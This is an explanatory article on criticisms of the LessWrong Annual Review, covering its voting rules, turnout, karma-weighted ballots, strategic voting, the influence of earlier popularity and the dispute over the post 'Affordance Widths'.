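# Criticisms of the LessWrong Annual Review's methods and its canon

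## How does the Review choose its posts, and what does it claim to do?

LessWrong is an internet forum about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Every winter since 2019, its users have held the LessWrong Annual Review (the Review), in which they nominate, criticise and vote on posts that are one to two years old. The highest-ranked posts enter a collection called Best of LessWrong, which is the closest thing the community has to a canon.

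Most of the criticism of the Review comes from LessWrong's own users and the staff who run it. They have complained that few people vote, that established users get more say, and that the ballot rewards strategic voting. Others think that posts that were popular from the start have an advantage, or that the winners reflect prestige and fashion. How much these criticisms matter depends on how the Review works and what it is for.

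Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, founded LessWrong in 2009, and Lightcone Infrastructure now owns it. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the running score is called karma. Users also collect karma from other people's votes on what they write, and the more they have, the more their own votes count. According to the site's voting guide, by jimrandomh and other contributors, a newcomer's strongest vote moves a score by 1 point, a user with 1,000 karma can move it by 6, and a user with at least 500,000 can move it by 16, the maximum. This number is the user's Strong Vote power, which the Review uses to weight ballots.

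Karma mostly reflects how people reacted to a post when it was new. In the Review, people judge posts again later, when, according to LessWrong's description of the process, the hype has faded and the flaws have had time to surface.

### The three phases

The LessWrong team names each Review after the year its posts appeared. The 2024 Review opened on 1 December 2025, and the team published the results on 7 February 2026. The 2024 Review reused the previous year's rules, which Raemon (2024) set out for the team in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*.

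The Review begins with two weeks of preliminary voting. A preliminary vote nominates a post and scores it, where 1 means that the post was good, 4 that it was quite important, and 9 that it was "a crucial piece of intellectual progress". A post with one positive vote appears on a dashboard where others can vote on it, and a post with two moves to the next phase. Voters need an account created before the year under review (before January 2023 for the 2023 Review). They can also nominate writing from elsewhere, such as a research paper or a post on someone's personal blog, by importing it as a link. Raemon argues that the Review should cover the whole literature, since a lot of research on existential risk from AI happens off the site.

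The Review now begins with a preliminary vote. For the 2018 Review, users instead nominated posts by writing comments in their favour, and a post needed two nominations. The team uses preliminary votes to cope with the number of posts, which grew from about 1,500 in the 2018 Review to 4,250 in the 2021 Review. The team also publishes the vote totals, so anyone who thinks a post ranked too high or too low has the following month to argue about it.

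That month is the discussion phase, when people write reviews. A review is a comment that evaluates one post, and anyone can write one, including people who cannot vote. Raemon suggests that reviewers say whether the post's claims are accurate and how they know, whether the post changed what they did, and whether they could test some part of it. On this view, a voter learns little from the word "overrated" and much more from a reviewer who has sent the post to seven people and can report what it helped them understand.

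A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote, so a critic who writes the first review of a weak post helps to put it on the ballot. Raemon thought the biggest problem with earlier Reviews was that people had little incentive to write careful reviews, which tended to vanish from sight soon after they appeared. Since the 2023 Review, the team has displayed reviews with 10 or more karma beside the winning posts, so criticism can stay visible after the vote. For example, the researcher John Wentworth's objections appear next to a leading post on AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

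The final vote lasts two weeks. Voters must at least skim the reviews before giving each post a score, which can be negative. Raemon asks each person to vote on six or more posts.

Each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength *n* uses *n*(*n* + 1)/2 of them, so a 1 uses 1 point, a 4 uses 10 and a 9 uses 45. Raising a vote from 8 to 9 takes 9 more points, as many as giving a 1 to nine other posts. This is a form of quadratic voting. In the comments under Raemon's post, the user DanielFilan objected that the scheme was not quadratic, but withdrew the objection after Oliver Habryka, who is on the LessWrong team, pointed out that *n*(*n* + 1)/2 equals *n*²/2 + *n*/2. Vanessa Kosoy, another user, proposed calling it "triangular voting", since 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on are the triangular numbers.

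Each extra unit of vote strength takes more points than the last, to make voters show how much they care. If every unit took the same number of points, a voter could put all their points into one favourite without penalty. Under the Review's rule, voters can still favour a few posts strongly, but they get less total strength. With 500 points, a voter can cast eleven votes of strength 9 (99 units in total), fifty votes of strength 4 (200 units), or five hundred votes of strength 1. If a voter uses more than 500 points, the software scales down all their votes in proportion.

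### From 4,826 posts to 50

Authors published 4,826 posts on LessWrong in 2024, and voters nominated 671 of them (14 percent). Of those, 196 received at least one review and a positive vote total. The team displays the top 50, about 1 percent of that year's posts.

The nomination stage removes by far the most posts, and it involves no argument. More than 4,100 posts dropped out because nobody nominated them. Readers may have judged these posts and found them wanting, or may just not have thought of them a year later. The nominations page helps people remember by listing the posts they voted on, commented on or read, which is sensible but favours posts they came across the first time round. The reviews, the part of the process most like scrutiny, cover only a small minority of a year's writing.

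Every Review since the second has opened in the first five days of December, so the Review of 2025 posts is due about now. As of 5 December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether that Review has opened or whether its rules have changed. In June 2026, LessWrong's list of Review posts ended with the 2024 results. The same page includes a warning that the team might change the process dramatically in future.

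### From books to a web page

The team turned the results of the Review's first three rounds, which covered posts from 2018, 2019 and 2020, into printed books that LessWrong still advertises on its Best of LessWrong page. The team thought print would give authors a reason to clean up old work, and that people read a book more patiently than a screen.

*New LessWrong review winner UI ("The LeastWrong" section and full-art post pages)* announced the web page that replaced the Review's books in February 2024. In it, team member kave explained that the books took a long time to make, required continuing staff attention to shipping, sales and new print runs, and reached only a small fraction of the essays' readers. The web page holds the top 50 posts of each year, sorted into six "books" with titles such as "Rationality", "World" and "Technical AI Safety". The team also set up prediction markets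 on whether posts with more than 100 karma would make their year's top 50. The reasoning, according to an automated notice in the announcement's comments, is that the Review is "hopefully" a better measure of enduring value than karma, and that a good forecast of its results could improve incentives immediately.

The vote does not bind the team. In 2019 the team expected to use "a lot of editor discretion" in making the first book, which might have held 10 to 50 posts. It used milder wording for the 2023 Review, saying that the results would be a strong indicator of what to include but that it reserved some right to make editorial judgments. A fixed top 50 leaves editors less to decide than a book does, and it gives the cutoff between the fiftieth and fifty-first posts an importance it did not have when editors chose how much to print.

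The page was briefly called "The LeastWrong", a name several users disliked. In the thread under *New LessWrong review winner UI*, one of them argued that the name would suggest the community had certified these posts as its most accurate. The user wrote that the community doesn't have the manpower to vet every post fully, and that people vote for many reasons besides accuracy, such as that a post mattered to them, that they refer to it often, or that they think its author makes the site better. The team's guidance on what a vote should mean had also changed over the years. Habryka changed the title to "Best Of LessWrong" and kept the pun in the web address.

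### What the Review is for

Two of the three aims the team gave when it launched the Review in November 2019 were to improve long-term feedback and rewards for authors, who otherwise received only karma, comments and the occasional citation, and to create a highly curated collection for people who do not follow the site daily. The team also offered $2,000 for the top few posts and up to $2,000 for reviewers.

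The remaining aim was to create common knowledge of where the community stands on controversial posts, so that users know what others think and know that others know it too. Karma is bad at this because a post can score highly either when everyone agrees with it or when it proposes an exciting hypothesis that many readers doubt, and those doubts appear only in comments from a vocal minority. The original plan was for the final vote to ask separately which posts seemed useful in retrospect and which seemed "epistemically sound". The current ballot has a single scale, for importance, so a voter who finds a post influential but wrong has to express both opinions in one number.

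Five years later, Raemon described the purpose differently, saying that the list of winners and the better incentives are only about half of it. The vote creates stakes, and Raemon cares most about a side effect of them, which is that people spend two months collectively rereading old posts, arguing about them and trying to fit the ideas into a bigger picture. Raemon admits to wondering every November whether the Review is worth the effort, and whether a week of voting would do instead.

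LessWrong also calls the Review "kind of like our site's peer review process", but the resemblance is loose. At an academic journal, an editor picks a few specialists, who usually report in confidence, and the paper appears only if it satisfies them. Reviewers on LessWrong choose themselves and write in public, a year or more after readers first saw the post, and a vote of the readership settles the outcome. Some of these differences were deliberate. The team had heard many complaints that journal refereeing was thankless, uneven and political, and was unsure in 2019 whether an open process or a small panel of judges would do better. The closest academic equivalent is probably the test-of-time award that some computer science conferences give to old papers. These awards also reward lasting influence, and nobody takes them as proof that a paper is free of errors.

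The same objection can be serious or trivial depending on which of the Review's aims is being judged. Low turnout is a problem for a process that claims to establish what the community thinks, and 363 people voted in the 2024 Review. It matters much less for a reading list, which a few dozen careful readers could compile well. Giving high-karma users extra weight distorts the picture of what the community thinks, but it may improve the list if karma tracks good judgment (Raemon calls it "a pretty messy indicator"). If popular posts have an advantage, the harm is mainly to how rewards are distributed, because authors who already gained karma are rewarded twice while the author of a post that gained recognition slowly gets nothing. The charge that prestige or fashion influences votes is most serious for the comparison with peer review, since it implies that voters are responding to something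 other than a post's merits.

Raemon's preferred aim, the conversation, is the hardest to test. The Review could achieve it even with a rather poor ranking, so no analysis of the votes could show that it had failed. But Raemon also says that the vote gives people a reason to have the conversation. If users stopped believing that the list meant much, they would presumably stop writing reviews too.

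## Do enough people vote, and does the ballot record what they think?

Few LessWrong users vote in the Review. In the first Review, which covered posts from 2018, the team let only users with 1,000 or more karma vote. Ben Pace (2020) reported for the team in *2018 Review* that 59 of the 430 eligible users voted (14 percent). The number of voters rose in each of the next five Reviews and fell in the latest one.

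| Posts from | Voters | Posts in the final vote | Votes cast | Votes per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 59 | 75 | 1,272 | 17 |
| 2019 | 88 | 116 | – | – |
| 2020 | 211 | 121 | 2,877 | 24 |
| 2021 | 238 | 149 | 2,870 | 19 |
| 2022 | 333 | 168 | 5,007 | 30 |
| 2023 | 408 | 209 | – | – |
| 2024 | 363 | 196 | – | – |

For 2023 and 2024, the number of posts leaves out any that finished without a positive score.

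Much of the early growth in turnout came from letting more people vote. The team admitted users with less karma to the 2019 vote, and 61 of that year's 88 voters had at least 1,000 karma, only two more than the year before. In *2019 Review* (2021), the results post by Raemon and Oliver Habryka, Habryka estimated that participation had grown by 30 to 80 percent, depending on the measure, and was less worried that interest would fade after the first year. Anyone who had registered before 2020 could vote in the next Review, according to Raemon's *2020 Review* (2022). Turnout more than doubled to 211 (Raemon, *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, 2022), then reached 238 for the 2021 Review (*Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, 2023). Habryka's *Vote in the LessWrong Review* (2024) set the cutoff for the 2022 Review at registration before 2021. By then the high-karma group had grown too, to 121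 of the 333 voters (Pace, *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 2024).

Many of the newer voters cast very few votes. The average voter judged about 22 posts in the 2018 Review and about 15 in the 2022 Review. The team now asks for at least six votes, but only 161 of the 408 people in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* cast that many, and 135 of 363 did so a year later. The number of reviewers has grown more slowly than the number of voters. There were 39 reviewers in the 2018 Review, 100 in the 2023 Review and 94 in the 2024 Review.

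### How far can a few votes move a post?

A post's score is the sum of its votes. In the 2018 Review the median post had 17 voters, and Pace estimated that a change of 10 to 15 points would move a post about ten places. Two or three moderately strong votes could do that, as could one very strong vote. Pace thought the posts at the very top were very unlikely to have ended up anywhere much different, but saw no reason to agonise over whether a post came 42nd or 43rd.

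One voter spent 465 of their 500 points on a single vote of −30 against "Realism about Rationality". By Pace's rule of thumb, that vote alone could have lowered the post by 20 to 30 places in a list of 75. The −30 was almost certainly deliberate. A commenter wondered whether the voter had meant it, because voters could sort posts into broad categories such as "No" and "Important" and let the software choose the numbers. But the team had set a limit of −6 on the vote the software could make from a single "No".

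Later Reviews had more votes per post, which should make the scores steadier, but they also had more posts to rank. Random error in a sum grows with the square root of the number of voters, while the gap between a well-liked post and a poorly liked one grows in proportion to that number, so going from 17 votes per post to 30 cuts the relative error by about a quarter. If ten places was the right margin for 75 posts, the margin for the 168 posts of the 2022 Review would be about 17 places. This rough estimate assumes that voters disagree as much as they did in the first Review and ignores the extra weight of high-karma users. If it is about right, a post in 50th place could belong anywhere from the low thirties to the high sixties, and only the top 50 appear on the Best of LessWrong page.

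The team has considered other ways to choose the winning posts. Under *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, a team member asked whether there was a principled way to do it, and passed on a colleague's suggestion to look for "cliffs", where the scores drop sharply. In the high-karma voters' scores, four posts stood out at the top, followed by groups of four and six, with perhaps another drop at number 53. A reader had once graded students in much the same way, so that nobody missed an A by a quarter of a percent. The team later chose a fixed top 50 instead.

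More voters would reduce the noise but would not make the result representative, because people choose whether to take part and presumably vote mostly on posts they have read.

### Was the turnout enough to justify a book?

The harshest complaint about turnout came from a commenter on *2018 Review*, who thought that with 10 to 20 voters per post, a printed book made no sense unless the voters were "buying 50+ books each". The team had promoted the vote heavily, even emailing inactive users, but the commenter believed many voters still hadn't understood the system. The commenter asked the team whether it had been worth the effort and what failure would have looked like.

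In reply, one user asked why only voters would want the book, and another suggested that a print run of 100 copies could be a souvenir for the community. The commenter answered that printing costs were hardly the main issue, and suspected the team mostly wanted to be able to say they had published a book.

A team member called these "really excellent questions", admitted that it was "not obvious that it was worth it, but still quite possible", and wanted a proper assessment before the team committed to a second Review. Another defender described the Review as an experiment in getting people to build on old ideas instead of focusing on whatever is currently popular, as people usually do online, but was not yet sure how well it had worked.

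According to a later comment in the thread, the book had sold 1,000 copies, or about 17 for every voter, so the earlier commenter was wrong to doubt that many more people would want the book than had voted. But they had also written that even 1,000 copies would not really justify a book, and good sales cannot show that 59 people picked the right essays. The earlier commenter's doubts about the resources involved seem more justified in hindsight, since the team stopped printing books partly because they took so much staff time.

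### Mistakes in the first count

Pace also disclosed two technical mistakes in the 2018 vote. In one, the ballot spent the first half of the voting period listing posts by number of nominations, fewest first, instead of in random order. A user called gjm spotted the problem. While voting was still open, the team estimated that posts near the top of the list had received 25 to 50 percent more votes, and then randomised the order. After the vote closed, Pace put the effect at 15 to 30 percent in the results post. The lower figure may reflect the days when the order was random.

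The bias hurt posts in the middle of the list. Posts with the fewest nominations were listed first and benefited from that position, while the most nominated posts were listed last and, by the team's first check, attracted just as many votes.

Pace thought the effect on the ranking was "pretty small", but that may be an underestimate. A typical post had 17 voters, so 15 to 30 percent more would be roughly three to five extra people, and Pace estimated that two or three could move a post ten places. However, people who vote on a post because it is near the top of the page may not feel strongly about it, and some will vote against it.

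Because of the other mistake, the first unit of every negative vote didn't count against the voter's budget. When the team corrected this, 18 people were over budget, so the team weakened each of those people's negative votes by one unit. A few posts moved by one place, and a smaller number moved by two or three.

The team also threw out one ballot, which had spent 10,000 points against a limit of 500. They had planned to scale down ballots that went slightly over, but scaling this one would have turned most of the person's votes into zeros. They made the decision without knowing who had cast the ballot or which posts it affected. The commenter who objected to the book blamed the organisers, arguing that the software should have stopped anyone from overspending. Another user replied that the points total turned red when a voter went over the limit, and that everyone else had stayed within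 it.

The known errors since then are minor. After the 2020 vote, for example, a reader noticed that the post ranked 105th was missing from the published table, probably because of a time-zone bug.

### Voting against posts to save points

Pace had proposed the voting system in *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* (2019) after a few hours' thought, and had asked people who knew more about the subject to show where it would fail. Voters described one weakness in the comments under the results. Only the differences between a person's votes affect the ranking, so a voter who lowers every vote by the same amount has the same effect but may use fewer points.

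Suppose there are 50 posts, and a voter wants to give ten of them a 10 and has no opinion about the other forty. Under the Review's cost rule, a 10 costs 55 points, so the ballot costs 550, which is over the 500-point budget. The voter can instead lower every score by 2, giving the ten favourites an 8 and everything else a −2. An 8 costs 36 points and a −2 costs 3, for a total of 480. The favourites still score 10 higher than the rest, and the voter has 20 points left.

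A commenter explained this by assuming that each vote uses points equal to its square. The total then depends on how widely a voter's votes spread around their average and on the average itself. Only the spread affects the ranking, so a voter wastes points whenever their average is far from zero. In the commenter's example, a voter gives five posts a 10 and the remaining 45 a 0, which uses 500 points. Lowering every vote by 1 reduces the total to 450.

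The saving is much smaller under the Review's actual rule. A vote uses points equal to half its square plus half its size, and the half-size part adds up over dozens of small negative votes. The same ballot therefore uses 275 points before the change and 270 after it, so the trick does little for a voter with only a few favourites. It did more during the 2018 vote, because an error let people cast −1 votes without using any points, and the ballot would have used 225.

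The commenter admitted subtracting 2 from all their default votes and doubted that anyone else had done so. They also pointed out that authors had a reason to go further, because they could not vote for their own posts but could help them by voting everyone else's down. Another user had noticed the trick but chose instead to put a lot of points behind a few underrated posts, hoping the editors would notice them.

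Few people seem to have used the trick of keeping their average vote at zero. In the 2018 Review, about 71 percent of the possible votes were neutral, and positive votes outnumbered negative ones by almost five to one. In the 2022 Review, 161 of 168 posts finished with a positive score. If most voters had averaged zero, the scores would have added up to roughly zero, and many more posts would probably have finished with a negative score.

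To fix this, the commenter proposed that the software shift every ballot to an average of zero before scaling it. Someone who disagreed wanted a positive vote to keep meaning that the voter liked the post, and a negative vote that they disliked it. The reply was that designers often have to choose between discouraging strategic voting and keeping honest votes easy to read, and that it is safer to lean towards the first because results spoiled by strategic voting are "neither good nor intelligible".

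For the 2019 Review, the team tried a button that let voters choose whether to renormalise their ballots. It is unconfirmed whether the button still exists. A comment under *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* said that centring votes on zero was still "technically the optimal way" to spend points, so the site evidently did not do it automatically. The commenter thought centring gave little advantage.

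People can also vote strategically by guessing how others will vote. In the thread under *2019 Review*, a user worried that an important post might fail if everyone assumed it was safe and spent their points elsewhere. Publishing the preliminary totals, as the team now does, makes that mistake less likely, but it also shows strategic voters where their points would matter most.

The team combined everything into one vote because of concerns about strategic voting. If they had asked only whether a post was well reasoned, the answers would still have influenced the book, and people who voted with the book in mind would have had more influence than those who answered honestly. In the comments under Raemon's *Reviewing the Review* (2020), a team member conceded that "the system wasn't well designed" and hoped to separate truth, usefulness and reputation the next time, but the current ballot still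 combines them.

### Blocs and unspent points

A complaint from 2022 was that voters could lift a whole category of posts, such as those about AI, above another. Small votes use few points under the Review's rule. In the 2018 Review, a voter could have given every AI post a 1 and every other post a −1 for 75 points, leaving 425 for their favourites. Five to eight people doing this would have opened a gap of 10 to 15 points between the two groups' scores, enough to move a post about ten places. But someone who sincerely thinks AI posts matter more might cast the same ballot, so nobody could tell the two kinds of voter apart from their votes.

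One commenter on the 2018 results wanted to see them recalculated with pairwise-bounded quadratic voting, which reduces the combined influence of people who tend to vote alike, whether they coordinated or just agreed. But voters could not easily tell how much their votes would count, since that would depend on how everyone else voted.

Another complaint, made in 2024, was that only very active readers can spend 500 points. The voting figures support this. The average voter in the 2022 Review cast 15 votes and would have needed to give each post a 7 or an 8 to use the whole budget. In the 2024 Review, 228 of the 363 voters cast fewer than six votes. Five votes of strength 9 use only 225 points, less than half the budget.

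The rule that stronger votes use more points barely constrains these voters, because they have points to spare and can give a 9 to everything they liked. Only heavy readers have to choose which posts to favor. A smaller budget would force more people to choose, but it would also reduce the influence of those who had read the most and were best able to compare posts.

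## Does karma decide the result, through voters' weights or posts' earlier popularity?

The team gives more weight to voters with more karma, so two people who spend the same number of points on a post can have very different effects on its result. A post's own karma may also affect the result. Many voters saw the post's score when it was new, and some helped raise it, so the Review may partly repeat a judgment the same people made a year earlier.

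### How the weights changed

Users with less than 1,000 karma could not vote in the 2018 Review. A year later the team let some of them vote, but said in *2019 Review* that high-karma users' votes would still count for more when the moderators chose essays for the book. The post gave no formula. For the 2020 Review the team published separate totals, and the main table showed only the votes of users with 1,000 or more karma. A reader who had missed the link to the full results complained that it would be unfair to open the vote to everyone and then ignore low-karma users, and suggested committing to a fixed weight. A team member had been considering counting high-karma users' votes three times, and this became the rule.

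Raemon came to dislike the 1,000-karma line, calling it an "arbitrary cliff" in the announcement of the 2023 Review. Raemon said it gave too much power to people just above it and too little to those who had been around much longer and had shown good judgment. Raemon first planned a sliding scale that would give no weight to votes from users with no karma. The team then settled on weighting votes by Strong Vote power, the multiplier it already used for everyday votes.

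| Voter's karma | Weight under the old rule | Weight on the planned scale | Weight since the 2023 Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | – | 3 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 3 | about 5 | 9 |
| 175,000 | 3 | about 9 | 14 |

The last column follows LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, and the two approximate figures continue Raemon's pattern of adding 1 for each doubling of karma.

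Only the ratios between voters' weights matter. Compared with a user with 1,000 karma, a user with 500 used to have a third of the weight and now has five-sixths, while a user with no karma has dropped from a third to a sixth. A user with 175,000 karma used to have the same weight as one with 1,000 and now has more than twice as much. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, users reach a weight of about 6 fairly quickly, most long-term users have 8 or 9, and a few have as much as 14.

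Suppose two people each give a post a 4, which uses 10 of their 500 points. If one has a multiplier of 6 and the other a multiplier of 14, their votes add 24 and 56 to the post's score. The first voter could nearly match the second by giving the post a 9 instead, for a total of 54, but that would use 45 points.

Pairs like this are rare, and group size has a larger effect. In the 2022 Review, users with at least 1,000 karma made up 36 percent of the voters, but their votes counted triple, which gave them 63 percent of the voting power if everyone voted equally heavily. If the same people voted under the current rule, with an average multiplier of 8 in the high-karma group and 3 or 4 outside it, the group's share would be 53 to 60 percent. These averages are guesses, but they suggest that the current rule took a little power from established users as a group while giving more to the most senior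 of them.

Unequal weights also add noise, because chance differences between a few heavily weighted voters don't average out as well. If some voters had triple weight, the 2022 Review's 333 voters would produce about as much relative random error as 254 equally weighted voters.

### The case against weighted voting

In *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* ("weighted voting must be destroyed", 2021), a user called Czynski argued that weighted votes in everyday karma push well-known users' writing onto the front page and to the top of comment threads, where readers take a high score as a sign that the community agrees.

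Readers can hide the scores, but Czynski thought this made almost no difference, because each reader assumes everyone else still sees them. Czynski compared this to the party game Hive Mind, in which players score points by writing the same answers as each other. If the prompt is "insect", players should write "spider", even if they all know a spider isn't an insect, because they expect the others to write it. Similarly, people who privately doubt a famous author may act as though everyone knows the author is right.

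A commenter asked why weighting votes made this worse, since readers would defer to famous authors anyway. Czynski answered that weighting extends respected users' influence from what they write to everything they vote for. The proposed remedies ranged from sorting posts and comments by unweighted votes to abolishing votes on comments.

Much of the argument depends on readers seeing a running score, so it applies less to the Review's final ballot. But the reply about endorsement still applies, because high-karma users help decide which posts are labeled "Best of LessWrong", and a newcomer reading the collection can't see how much of a post's support came from them.

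A member of the LessWrong team defended weighting in the comments: "I want the people who've proven themselves to have more say." They named several writers who had arrived unknown, earned reputations by writing excellent posts, and then shaped the site's culture. They accepted that weighted karma was "a strong bet" on that culture being healthy, but thought the bet was going fairly well. They also argued that the Review helps correct for authors who chase karma, since its results did not simply track karma scores. That part of the defence is weaker now that the Review takes voters' weights directly from the karma system. If karma rewards the wrong people, those people also get more weight in the Review's vote.

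Another argument for weighting votes by karma is that it helps prevent people who arrive when something becomes popular from dominating the voting, as they do on most of the internet. The Review has less need of this protection because it already excludes recently registered accounts.

Neither side had much evidence. One commenter pointed out that even if social proof is harmful, weighted voting could still be worthwhile if people with better judgment tend to earn more karma. Czynski would have to show that high-karma users judge worse than others, or that their votes drown out valuable outsiders. Another commenter asked for a few high-quality posts by little-known users that had strangely low scores, and nobody supplied any. The user who believed they had been the first to propose weighted voting on LessWrong accepted Czynski's criticism and was embarrassed not to have foreseen the problem,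 but wasn't sure that it outweighed the benefits of weighting.

Czynski's opinion of the Review itself was much harsher. Czynski had given up partway through several years' selections, and thought that a random post from the archives of Zvi Mowshowitz or Scott Alexander would be better than the best of the Review nine times out of ten. Yet high-karma voters in the 2019 Review put three posts by Alexander and one by Mowshowitz in their top 15. Czynski may well have found the other eleven poor, but that would count against weighting votes by karma only if an unweighted vote would have chosen better posts.

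### Did the weights change who won?

The 2020 Review offers the best test, because the team published separate totals for different groups of voters. Among all voters, "microCOVID.org", which introduced an online calculator for the risk of catching COVID-19 from everyday activities, won by a wide margin. Users with 1,000 or more karma ranked Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines first, a long report that tried to forecast when AI would transform the world. The report also had a very large lead among members of the Alignment Forum, a site with restricted membership where researchers discuss how to make AI systems behave as intended. One reader found this unsurprising, since they expected high-karma users to favour technical posts on that subject.

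When the team combined the results with triple weight for high-karma users, "microCOVID.org" still won easily. The weights therefore didn't change the winner, but the 2018 Review's rule would have, because only high-karma users could have voted. The team member handling the results thought that perhaps both posts should get extra prize money, since each had won a different vote.

The team found little other difference near the top, though two posts swapped tenth and eleventh place depending on which group's votes it used. In the 2019 Review, it had found no major differences in the top ten or among the 40 to 50 posts that were candidates for the book. But most of that year's voters were in the high-karma group, so the team was mostly comparing that group with itself. It would have learned more by comparing high-karma users with everyone else. The 2020 comparison covered only the top ten,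 so it left out the posts around the current cutoff at 50.

For 2020, outsiders could compare high-karma voters with everyone else by subtracting the high-karma total from the overall total. One reader built a spreadsheet that gave high-karma users double weight and showed how each post's rank changed. Outsiders can't do this for the last two Reviews because *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026) show each vote before multiplying it by the voter's weight, to protect voters' anonymity.

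The worry about anonymity is reasonable, because on a ballot of 1s, 4s and 9s, a published vote of 56 could only be a 4 from someone with a multiplier of 14, and very few users have one. But without the multipliers, outsiders can't check that the team calculated the final scores correctly. They can compare the official ranking with the raw vote totals, but they can't tell which voters caused the differences, whether high-karma users disagreed with the rest, or how a flatter scale would have changed the results. When announcing the 2023 Review, Raemon had promised separate results for users with 1,000 or more karma, as in earlier years. Group totals like these would answer most of these questions with little risk to anonymity.

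### Do popular posts win again?

Even if every vote had the same weight, a post that was popular when it was new might have an advantage. After the 2018 vote, a reader calculated a correlation of 0.355 between posts' karma and their Review scores, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation rose to 0.425 without one outlier, "Affordance Widths", which voters had marked down because of its author. The correlation between karma and final rank was −0.46, negative only because the best post has the lowest rank number. Squaring these figures shows that karma accounts for between 13 and 21 percent of the variation.

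Habryka wrote in *2019 Review* that the vote had shown "little correlation" with karma in both years. Habryka saw this as a check on whether the Review was worth the effort, since a ranking that basically repeated the karma scores would have told the team very little. "Little" understates the 2018 correlation, and Habryka gave no figure for 2019. But the main point still holds, because the 2018 correlation leaves most of the differences in posts' vote results unexplained. Sorting the 2018 finalists by karma would have produced a noticeably different list.

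The 2018 figure covers only the posts that reached the final vote, a small fraction of the year's total. This probably makes karma look less important than it was, since most of the excluded posts presumably had low karma and too few nominations. The low-karma posts that reached the ballot were also unusual in having enough supporters to get there. Popularity may have mattered most at the nomination stage, which this calculation doesn't measure.

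A positive correlation between posts' earlier popularity and their Review results is also hard to interpret, because it could have at least three causes. Good posts should do well both when they are new and a year later, and if voters are at all consistent, they will favour the same posts twice. This is what the Review is supposed to measure. Popular posts also stay on the front page for longer, so more people read them and can vote for them in the Review, which is an accident of exposure. Finally, some people may vote for a post because they remember that others liked it, and only this is herding. The team could try to separate these causes by comparing people who first read a post during the Review with people who read it when it was new.

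One reader of the 2018 data saw Review scores rise with karma up to about 150, but saw no clear relationship above that. The reader took this as weak evidence of herding, with very popular posts attracting upvotes simply because they already had so many. If that is right, the herding was in everyday karma and the Review partly corrected it, since its voters didn't reward the extra popularity. A team member suggested that another possible cause was that users had to cast all their everyday votes at full strength until June 2018. Someone else thought the correlation looked good all the way up, apart from three large outliers at the top of the ranking.

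The ballot has also favoured familiar posts. In the 2022 Review, according to *Vote in the LessWrong Review*, each voter saw the posts they had already given a karma vote at the top of the list, marked with a green stripe that was darker for strong upvotes. This helped people find posts they could judge, but posts near the top of a list can attract more votes, as happened with the accidental ordering in the first Review. The nominations page had a similar bias until the 2023 Review, because it listed only posts the user had voted on.

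Since the 2023 Review, the same multiplier has applied to a user's strong everyday votes and to their Review votes. If high-karma users have distinctive tastes, those tastes now push both scores in the same direction, and the correlation between karma and Review rank may have risen. Anyone could check this with the published karma scores and Review ranks.

### A comparison with the EA Forum

*Karma Police* reports a similar correlation for the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, between the forum's karma ranking and its Decade Review, in which users scored older posts from −9 to 9. The correlation was 0.47, but the method makes it hard to compare with LessWrong's figures.

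The analysis used the top 150 posts in the Decade Review and the top 371 by karma, adjusted because older posts had fewer potential voters. More than half of the Decade Review posts weren't among those 371, and all of these received the same made-up karma rank of 1,000. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a post made the karma list, and a different placeholder could have changed it. Its author called the work "mediocre" and invited others to improve it.

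The number of missing posts is more informative than the correlation. If more than half of the Decade Review's top 150 were outside the top 371 by karma, the later vote ranked many posts much higher than karma had. But the author warned that the Decade Review probably still undervalued posts that were extremely useful to a small group. Everyday voters also tend to upvote posts that most of them can understand, so agreement between the two rankings could reflect a shared preference for accessible posts as well as good judgment.

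### When criticism helps a post

Reviews could help correct a popular post's reputation, but a commenter on the 2024 Review's announcement complained that the entry rule discourages critics from writing them. A post needs at least one review to get onto the ballot, and even a hostile one counts. The site also moves posts with at least one review to the top of the list for voters, so a critic who writes the first review draws more attention to the post. A critic could wait for someone else to write a positive review first, but the commenter thought this would be a nuisance.

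The commenter proposed letting people flag a review as critical, so that it wouldn't count towards entry. The site could add a checkbox, or treat a review as critical whenever its author had voted against the post. The commenter didn't mention that the automatic version would undermine voters' anonymity, which the team hides the multipliers to protect. If a post had one review and still failed to qualify, everyone could infer that the reviewer had voted against it.

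A team member acknowledged the problem but didn't commit to a fix. They added that any review makes a post more visible on the front page, where people who liked it may see it and vote for it. They thought this could help or hurt a critic, depending on whether the critic was attacking a popular post or explaining the faults of one that people already thought was weak. They weren't sure it needed solving.

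The rule probably does the least harm to very popular posts, because someone is likely to review them favourably anyway. It matters more for posts with a few quiet supporters, where a critic's review might be the only one. Another user in the same thread asked why a post with no reviews was eligible for the final vote, so the site may not have enforced the rule consistently.

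## Does the canon record insight, or one community's prestige and fashion?

Raemon, who ran the first Review, worried afterwards that voters had ranked posts by prestige instead of by truth or usefulness. In a comment under *2018 Review*, Raemon wrote that the results were probably still decent, because LessWrong users mostly give prestige to writing that is true and useful, though one score had clearly come from something other than truth or usefulness.

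### "Affordance Widths"

"Affordance Widths", a post about how some people can behave in ways that would get others into trouble, finished on about −140. Raemon thought its idea was basically true. On its merits, the post might not have made Raemon's top 35 and might even have ended below zero, but Raemon doubted that voters who didn't know the author would have pushed it that low. Raemon assumed that any post by an equally unpopular author would do about as badly, even if its ideas were important.

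Reviewers had struggled with the same problem. One wrote that people should ideally judge a post without considering its author, which is why many reviewers elsewhere work from anonymous copies. Another reviewed only the post's ideas, but added that the context mattered in deciding whether to print it.

A user who had put a lot of points against the post defended the vote. They had understood the question to be whether the post belonged in a "Best of 2018" collection, so they took everything into account. They thought the essay was "merely mediocre" as a piece of reasoning, but they were mainly concerned about the message that printing it would send to vulnerable readers. They offered to vote differently in future, and suggested a separate process for raising such concerns in public or with the moderators. A team member replied that the vote was fine under the rules, and that the team should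 improve them.

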